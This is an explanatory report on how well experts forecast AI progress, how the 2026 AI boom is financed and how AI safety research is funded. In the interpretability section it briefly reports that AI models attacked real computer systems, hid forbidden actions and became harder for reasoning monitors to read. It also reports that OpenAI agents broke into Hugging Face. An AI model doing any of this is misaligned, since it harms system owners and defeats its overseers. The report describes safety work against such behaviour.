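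LEAP's experts were less accurate in forecasting AI progress on a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was five of only 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three of those five. The advance was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2030 was still five years too late.

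### Forecasting tournaments

Unlike AI researchers, superforecasters are selected for their skill at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics.

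Metaculus offers a larger sample. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events with a track record. If something has happened s times in n opportunities, the rule gives

chance of its happening next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by a score of 1.25 on questions of all kinds but by only 0.88 on AI questions. The AI forecasts were therefore useful, but had only about 70 per cent of the usual advantage. AI may be unusually hard to predict, or the site may have chosen harder questions about it.

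### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a given success rate. If a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a programmer two hours, its 50 per cent time horizon is two hours. Its 80 per cent time horizon is shorter, because the model is more reliable on shorter tasks.

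In April 2026 the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours. LEAP's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The time horizon had already risen most of the way to the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

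The same experts saw a 50% chance of an eight-hour time horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so they expected growth to slow to roughly one doubling every three years. Superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028.

Growth has not slowed so far. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that 50 per cent time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If 80 per cent time horizons grew at the same rate from the Mythos result, they would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. This extrapolation suggests that the experts' date for this milestone was several years too late, although the two measures may grow at different rates.

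### Whether the error has changed direction

Nearly all the dates that AI's founders forecast were too early, and the 1972 poll was too early by a smaller proportion. Some 2016 forecasts were too early and others too late. Since about 2022, most of the measurable errors have come from AI doing things sooner than experts expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In the 1960s, the boldest forecasts also came from people who were building the systems and seeking money for them, but today's leaders have been wrong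 by months instead of decades.

The change of direction is clearest for work done entirely on a computer. Physical tasks have more often come later than forecast. In the mid-2010s, carmakers were too optimistic about driverless cars, and experts were too optimistic about robots folding laundry. Moving every date earlier because of the recent record in mathematics and programming would probably make the dates for some physical work less accurate.

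Nobody knows whether forecasts for HLMI itself are too early or too late, because the few forecast dates that have passed had low probabilities attached. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2022, and the 2016 survey gave 10 per cent by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by either date, which is what should happen nine times out of ten if such forecasts are sound. The 2023 survey gave 10 per cent by 2027, and if that year passes without HLMI, it will be equally weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

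### From benchmarks to HLMI

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* could be taken to suggest that HLMI may be on course for 2030, because respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030.

Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If both groups predict benchmarks equally well, benchmark accuracy can't show which of them is right about HLMI.

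Forecasters who disagree about AGI timelines can still predict similar benchmark scores because their dispute is partly about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Someone with Erdil's view can predict rapidly rising scores and still think they reveal little about how well AI can do most jobs. Benchmark problems usually have clear instructions and quick feedback, while AI research at a company may involve millions of lines of code, several projects at once, and no agreed test of success.

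The definition of HLMI creates another difficulty. It requires machines to do every task, so its date is the date of the last task:

HLMI date = latest of (date of task 1, date of task 2, …, date of task n).

A forecaster could be right about 999 tasks out of 1,000 and still be 30 years wrong about HLMI because of the last task. That task might be installing electrical wiring in a new house, which respondents in 2023 expected to be 17 years away. Errors on benchmarks tend to cancel out in an average, but the HLMI date is the latest in a list of dates, so a single error can shift it. Some groups reduce this problem by leaving out physical work. The AI Futures Project describes HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI reads the wording of the same survey as apparently including robotics.

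HLMI could also arrive sooner than benchmark trends suggest. If AI takes over most AI research, it may speed up progress on the remaining tasks, including robotics. In 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds that this argument was broadly correct, including its claim that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

Finally, predicting a test score one year ahead is much easier than predicting an event decades away. A forecaster can extend a recent trend in test scores, but there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over longer periods. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many of the questions in its 2022 tournament that could help answer this will not resolve until 2030.

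## Who pays for the present boom

The AI Impacts survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence are based on the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so they hold only if someone keeps paying for the research. In 2026, the largest technology companies' spending on data centres overtook the cash from their operations. Until then, it was nearly true of these companies that AI paid for itself, as people who expect no funding collapse often argue it does now.

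### Four sources of money

Customers pay AI companies by subscription or by usage. Established companies also draw on profits from their other businesses, such as search advertising. AI companies raise more money by selling shares to investors and bonds to lenders. They also rent data centres on leases of up to 30 years, which spread the cost of a building much as a loan would.

Sales and existing profits count as commercial self-funding. Investors and lenders provide money because they expect income later, and they can stop if they change their minds.

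A common test of whether a company can pay for its own growth is free cash flow:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending.

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, received $42.3 billion from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 and had capital spending of $51.4 billion. Its free cash flow was therefore −$9.1 billion.

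Alphabet still made a profit of $26.5 billion that quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Profit and cash differ partly because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. If a company pays $6 billion for chips it expects to use for six years, its cash falls by $6 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. The chips keep reducing its profit for years after it stops buying them.

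The table gives recent figures for six companies. The capital spending plans come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

| Company | Income | Free cash flow | Spending and fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business customers; no public accounts | Not public | $122 billion from investors in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months | About $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | $630 billion to $800 billion of computing contracts; about $105 billion from selling shares in November |
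| Alphabet | $127.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, half of it from search | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter | Up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026; $41 billion from shares and debt in the third quarter |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing and advertising | Negative in the third quarter | $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| Meta | Mainly advertising | Negative in the third quarter | Up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026; over $800 billion of future commitments |
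| Microsoft | Nearly $134 billion of profit in its latest financial year | $18.6 billion in the third quarter | About $170 billion of capital spending in 2026; $25 billion of bonds in October |

OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus, but confidentially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its stock-market debut in 2027.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), it was the first company to go public whose main business is making frontier AI models. Its accounts are therefore the best public evidence on whether selling AI can pay for developing it.

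Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The notes gain value when Anthropic does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays out no cash. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million. Similarly, an accounting charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

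Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. Parekh calculates from the prospectus that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 this had fallen to 48 cents, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Its free cash flow for the half-year was about $3.45 billion, so by the usual test it was funding itself.

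But Anthropic also received $110.8 billion from investors and lenders in the same six months, almost seven times its revenue. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and at the end of June it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion.) Investors were mostly paying in advance for future computing.

Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for future computing, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent, or about $441 billion. Anthropic raised roughly $105 billion by selling shares in November, including $26 billion from business partners. That money and the cash it already held cover only a little more than half of the commitments it cannot cancel. Customers or further fundraising will have to cover the rest.

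Parekh and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both put the total commitments at about $800 billion. A rough calculation shows how much revenue that requires:

revenue needed per year = computing bill per year / computing cost per dollar of revenue.

Paying the $800 billion evenly over ten years would cost Anthropic $80 billion a year. If computing continues to cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $167 billion in annual revenue (80 / 0.48). Paying over five years would require about $333 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow to between two and a half and five times its present level.

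At the third quarter's growth rate of 45 per cent, that would take seven to thirteen months. But growth had already slowed from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter, and Anthropic expects it to slow further, possibly by a lot. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, also fell from 19 per cent in the second quarter to 11 per cent in the third.

Some of the contracts in the headline totals are easy to leave. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The full contract is worth around $45 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is less than $4 billion. The short notice period protects Anthropic in a downturn but makes SpaceX's income less secure.

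### Companies with older businesses

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to Ehsan. Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

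A gap of $14 billion is small for companies of this size, but they also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, mostly in dividends, and had to fund those payments from savings, borrowing or selling shares. They had already cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so cutting them further would save little.

Alphabet's accounts help separate AI income from other profits. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing and AI models, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, about a fifth of Alphabet's capital spending that quarter. Search advertising still paid for much of the rest. The comparison is rough because cloud computing includes much besides AI, and Alphabet's chief executive credits AI with increasing the number of searches.

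The gap will probably widen. Rijo (2026) points out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. If its operations bring in the same $42 billion as before, its free cash flow will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

Microsoft still funds its capital spending with cash from operations. But it expects that spending to rise from $39 billion to more than $50 billion next quarter, and it has just sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017.

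The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count that puts the same five companies' future commitments at $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet started and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier.

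This total is only a rough measure of AI spending, because it includes some consumer hardware at Meta and media licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out existing leases and debt, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes. Some orders fall due within months, while some leases run for decades. A long lease can require the tenant to keep paying a data centre's owner after a downturn begins, but it does not require the tenant to do any AI research there.

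### Circular financing

Circular financing occurs when a supplier invests in its own customer, which then uses money from investors to buy the supplier's products. Google's dealings with Anthropic are a documented example:

1. Google, the chip maker Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares when it went public.
2. Anthropic has contracts to buy about $115 billion of computing from Google Cloud.
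3. When Anthropic pays for that computing, Google records the payments as cloud revenue.
4. Growing cloud revenue makes it easier for Alphabet to justify building more data centres.

Some of Google's money can therefore return to it as sales. Those sales are real, because Anthropic uses the computing power to develop models and serve paying customers. Circular financing becomes dangerous when investors treat the supplier's revenue and the customer's fundraising as separate signs of demand. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could lose both a large customer and part of its investment.

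The $26 billion in new money from these partners pays for only 3 to 4 per cent of Anthropic's computing commitments. But the companies have other financial ties. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic leases Google chips from a separate company set up to buy them. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip firm Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom and the lenders could lose money too.

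These connections make it harder to tell how much of the boom is self-funded. The $542.9 billion that the five large companies received from operations includes payments from AI developers, some of which were spending investors' money. The share that comes from end users and older businesses is therefore below 97 per cent, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it.

### The payers of 1970, 1985 and 2026

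| | 1970 | 1985 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | DARPA in the United States; the Science Research Council in Britain | DARPA, venture investors and large companies | A few very large technology companies, their investors and lenders, and paying customers |
| Motive | Basic research and long-term military benefit | Military systems, competition with Japan, and expected sales | Present and expected sales, and fear of falling behind rivals |
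| Why they left, or might leave | Pressure to show military uses; doubts about results | Disappointing sales, high maintenance costs and new priorities at DARPA | Sales growing too slowly to cover commitments; investors and lenders refusing more money |

The present boom involves far more money than the boom of the 1980s. Senator's estimate of private investment in 1985 plus that year's federal total comes to about $1.2 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 700 times as much, or more than 200 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

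The number of decision-makers has not grown in proportion to the funding. In 1970 a policy change at one agency could reshape American AI research. Five corporate boards decide most of the construction of AI infrastructure in 2026, and they watch one another closely. If one board cut its plans, shareholders would ask the other four why they had not done the same.

In one respect, Google and Microsoft have a firmer reason to invest in AI than many companies had in 1985, during the expert-systems boom. Many of those companies were still looking for a use for AI, while Google and Microsoft already sell AI services to customers who are buying more. But competition can make companies spend more than the sales justify, and they can all reconsider that spending at the same time.

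### Has the pattern changed?

The best argument that AI has escaped its old cycle is the size of its revenue. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025. In June, PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, conservatively estimated that Anthropic's existing customers spend 40 per cent more each year, which companies do not usually do when a product has disappointed them.

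AI is also much more widely used than expert systems were. Alphabet says its Gemini app has a billion users. Those people would not stop using it if investment fell, and their subscriptions and the advertising they see would keep bringing in money.

Governments have also become more interested, since the United States and China both regard AI as a source of military and economic power. That interest may not protect funding, as rivalry with Japan did not stop DARPA from cutting AI after 1987. The sums are also too large for a government to replace easily, since half of the $828 billion equals about 40 per cent of American defence spending.

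AI companies have committed money faster than they have earned it. The technology research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. Anthropic also depends on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue. Even if the companies keep growing rapidly, they could disappoint investors who were counting on faster growth.

Dependence on financial markets is new for most of these companies. In the 1990s and 2000s, a fall in Alphabet's or Microsoft's share price would have had little effect on their ability to pay for research. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day, partly because of worries about AI spending. The companies kept their cash and their plans, so this was not a funding collapse. But Alphabet now sells shares to help pay for its data centres, so it raises less money per share when its price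 falls.

Investors were still buying in late November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold more of them than it had intended. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had reported as the expected range three weeks earlier. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes one investment manager who called even this valuation "too rich for our tastes".

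Opinion is also divided on how much negative free cash flow matters. A JPMorgan specialist quoted by Ehsan said investors care much more about earnings per share. If so, the companies could keep spending more cash than they bring in for some time. But they will gradually deduct the cost of today's chips from earnings, so the spending will eventually reduce earnings too.

A repeat of the 1970s or 1980s, in which most AI funding disappears, looks unlikely while customers pay this much. A large fall in investment is much more plausible, but even if capital spending halved, the five largest spenders would still spend more than $400 billion a year.

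### The telecoms crash

The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 shows that investment in a technology can collapse while its use keeps growing. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Internet traffic was doubling roughly once a year, but many expected it to double every few months.

That difference grew quickly. If traffic doubles every four months, a network needs eight times its original capacity after a year. A company that builds for this but sees traffic double only once will use a quarter of its network, and may be unable to repay its loans despite the growth.

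Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July. Capital spending by American carriers fell by about half within a few years, while internet traffic kept growing. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had lent money to their customers, a form of circular financing, and lost both the loans and future orders when those customers failed. Lucent cut more than half its jobs and scaled back research at Bell Labs.

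The same could happen to AI. Revenue might double in a year when companies had built for it to quadruple. Customers would keep their AI services, perhaps at lower prices, but companies would cancel data centres and might cut research that did not promise quick sales. Existing revenue protects the computers that serve customers more than it protects the ones researchers use for experiments.

Spare AI capacity would also lose its value faster than spare fibre. Fibre laid in 2000 stayed useful for many years, and companies could buy it cheaply from bankrupt owners. At the rates of improvement that Grunewald cited, a new AI chip will offer about four to sixteen times as much computing power per dollar as one bought six years earlier. Researchers might get cheap computing for a few years after a crash, but the surplus would not sustain AI progress for a decade.

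Many of the fibre companies were new and had little income besides what their networks could earn, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profitable older businesses and could stop building without going bankrupt. Their suppliers and the specialised AI companies are more exposed.

### Senator's three endings

Senator compares today's boom in large language models with expert systems. Both technologies capture human knowledge, but language models learn it from vast amounts of unchecked text. Learning this way is far cheaper per fact than writing rules by hand and covers many more subjects, but people cannot easily read or correct what a model has learned.

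In both booms, researchers crowded into one approach. Senator counted papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at the main American AI conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first conference, in 1980, had eight with "expert" or "expert system" in the title. If language models disappointed investors, many researchers would have to change subjects at the same time.

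Both booms also relied on specialized hardware. Lisp machines came from small firms that lost their market to cheaper general-purpose computers, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world. This makes a collapse of hardware makers like that of the 1980s less likely, but it also means a fall in AI spending would do far more damage to the wider economy.

Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end:

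- Disillusionment follows when a technology does not meet inflated expectations. Companies close their projects, research money dries up and scientists avoid the old name. He places expert systems here.
- Realism means that a boom deflates slowly. People learn what the technology can do and use it as one part of larger systems.
- Explosion means that the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. His example is the internet, although he mentions "growing pains" after the 1990s.

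Senator hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than either extreme. He also describes how a collapse could happen even if products do not disappoint. Competing companies might release systems without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, which would lead to heavy regulation and a loss of funding.

The same years of the internet's history were an explosion for users and disillusionment for people who had bought WorldCom's bonds, so a single category can't describe both experiences. A forecaster should estimate separately how useful AI will become and how much money investors will make, because researchers can lose their jobs even when the technology succeeds.

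Some of Senator's evidence for caution is also out of date. He cites a 2025 finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI trials were failing, but Anthropic's revenue has since grown more than tenfold. Many trials may still fail, but enough have succeeded to create a large market. Senator also points to expert systems that automated only a small part of a job, and how much of a job AI automates is still a good test of whether customers will keep paying.

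### Warning signs

A developing funding collapse would be visible in several published figures. The levels in the right-hand column are judgements, because no one has been able to test them on a boom like this.

| Figure | Latest value | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX | Up to $828 billion in 2026 | Plans for less than the year before at three or more of them |
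| Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 103% in the first nine months of 2026 | A rising share while borrowing becomes more expensive |
| Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue | $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026 | More than $1, as in early 2025 |
| Anthropic's growth in revenue over the previous quarter | 45% in the third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero while its computing bills rise |
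| Future commitments by the five companies in Bloomberg's count | $3.2 trillion | Cancelled leases, or large payments to escape contracts |
| Sales of shares and bonds | Anthropic sold shares above its planned price | Several companies withdrawing sales or accepting much lower prices |

The first signs of a downturn would probably be slower sales growth and failed fundraising. Companies would then lower their spending plans, and suppliers' orders would fall. Spending might hold up for another year because of contracts already signed. A forecaster who waited for total spending to fall would therefore notice the downturn late, as in 1988.

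None of these figures is enough alone to identify a funding collapse. Capital spending could fall because companies had finished a round of building, or because better chips provided the same computing power for less money. A fall would be more worrying if companies also bought less computing and hired fewer researchers. The fall would have to last two years to count as a funding collapse, and by then many of the people affected would already have left.

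## Who pays for AI safety research, and what would survive a crash

Outside the AI companies, a few wealthy donors pay for most AI safety research. Some of them hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so a fall in AI share prices could cut safety funding even while AI products kept selling.

### From private institutes to large donors

The field began with small private gifts. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from the technology entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute set out to build AI but turned to safety within a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which used it to start a research grant programme.

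Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, then emerged as a much larger funder. It distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to an estimate quoted by Longterm Wiki. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts its 2025 spending at $409 million. About $85 million of that went through a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and the remainder is still about seven times the 2023 estimate.

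| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund; Lightcone Commons | $35 million | $109 million | Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
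| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient Giving allocated its $1 billion to catastrophic risks, a broader category than AI. By the autumn, its public records listed $287 million of grants for the year. Three awards missing from those records bring the figure to about $527 million: $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the safety group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. The total also counts some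 money twice because a few funders give to one another.

### Companies, governments and universities

AI companies do not publish their safety budgets. For Google DeepMind, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives only the whole company's spending, £1.3 billion in 2024, which leaves out most of its computing costs. Safety and product work also overlap. A team that stops a model from deleting a customer's files is doing both, so even an honest company would struggle to separate the two in its accounts.

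Companies also give some support to outsiders. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. A fund that the leading AI companies set up in 2023 with at least $10 million now seems to be winding down.

Government spending is easier to trace but scattered across many programmes. Britain started its AI safety taskforce, which became a permanent institute, with £100 million in 2023. Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024. Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, has more than £27 million, including gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and private donors. Counting it all as government money would overstate the project's independence from the AI industry.

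Universities rely mostly on outside funders for AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, divided $10 million among 27 research projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. In the United States, DARPA is again funding safety research. It and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that gives one-year awards of about $1.5 million for university research on interpreting and controlling AI.

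A total for all four kinds of funder would be a guess, because the philanthropic figure could be wrong by several hundred million dollars, and spending inside companies could be less than philanthropic spending or several times more.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety research has already lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a charitable arm called the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

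FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other money. Others worried about grants they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover earlier payments. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay $26.8 million.

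Open Philanthropy invited stranded recipients to apply for funding, and other donors offered emergency grants. It is unclear how much of the lost money they replaced. This help also left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

FTX's bankruptcy had nothing to do with demand for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, and investment in AI then rose steeply. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of one animal-welfare charity said that effective altruists, who try to give where each dollar does the most good, had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But having more funders does not help much if they all own the same kind of asset.

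### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which set itself a four-year deadline. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

That wording promised a fixed amount, not a continuing share. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year (an assumed rate), a fifth of the 2023 total would be 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. OpenAI seems not to have kept even this smaller promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the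 computing power it needed.

OpenAI was growing fast at the time and raised $6.6 billion from investors five months later. The team ran short because it lost an internal competition for computers that OpenAI could also use for products and larger models, not because the company ran out of money. According to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI closed two more safety teams, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment.

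Closing a team did not always end its research. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar work, while Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. They could do this because rival employers and investors had plenty of money. In a general crash, researchers who lost their jobs would have fewer places to go.

### Government institutes and other closures

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and changed the institutes' priorities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Neither closed, and the American centre now works on AI Forge. As in the 1990s, some research continued under a different name. Researchers who study cyberattacks probably gained from the change,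 while those who study bias had less reason to expect support.

Some organisations closed partly because of institutional conflict. Oxford University shut the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 after years of conflict with its Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring or raising money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. It used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, but gave only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers blamed, among other things, institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. A successor started with less than $1 million of the old fund's money.

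Formal promises can also change during a boom. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not provide the necessary safeguards, and adopted a more flexible policy. According to Huxiu, the company said the limits on AI capability had proved harder to define than it expected.

None of these events followed a fall in AI funding. Safety programmes have so far ended most often for other reasons, so forecasters can't assume that safety funding is secure until the next AI winter.

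### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, changed its research programme without losing its funding. It had spent years on reverse engineering, which means dividing a network into understandable parts and describing how they together produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

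One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents. Its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability can provide some evidence of this.

Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Many models work through a problem in text before answering, and a monitor can read this text for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It has found that translating this activity into ordinary text is easier than fully explaining the model's mechanisms,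 but the results are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and Smith describe a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team had also found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

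DARPA's managers also asked for practical results sooner in the 1970s, but they were imposing a funder's wishes on researchers. At Anthropic and DeepMind, the researchers themselves cited scientific reasons and urgent problems. Still, two of the best-funded groups in the field have moved away from the long-term version of this research within a year. Anyone who thinks safety requires a full understanding of neural networks now has to rely more on other groups. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 researchers work on the approach full-time, some at the large laboratories.

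### Donors whose wealth is AI equity

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming dependent on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which depends on a Coefficient Giving grant and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

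Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 gave some of this funding a market value. The company had given 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. About half its employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds one or three shares for each one they give. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that these commitments were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion four days later, when the shares had fallen to $87.64.

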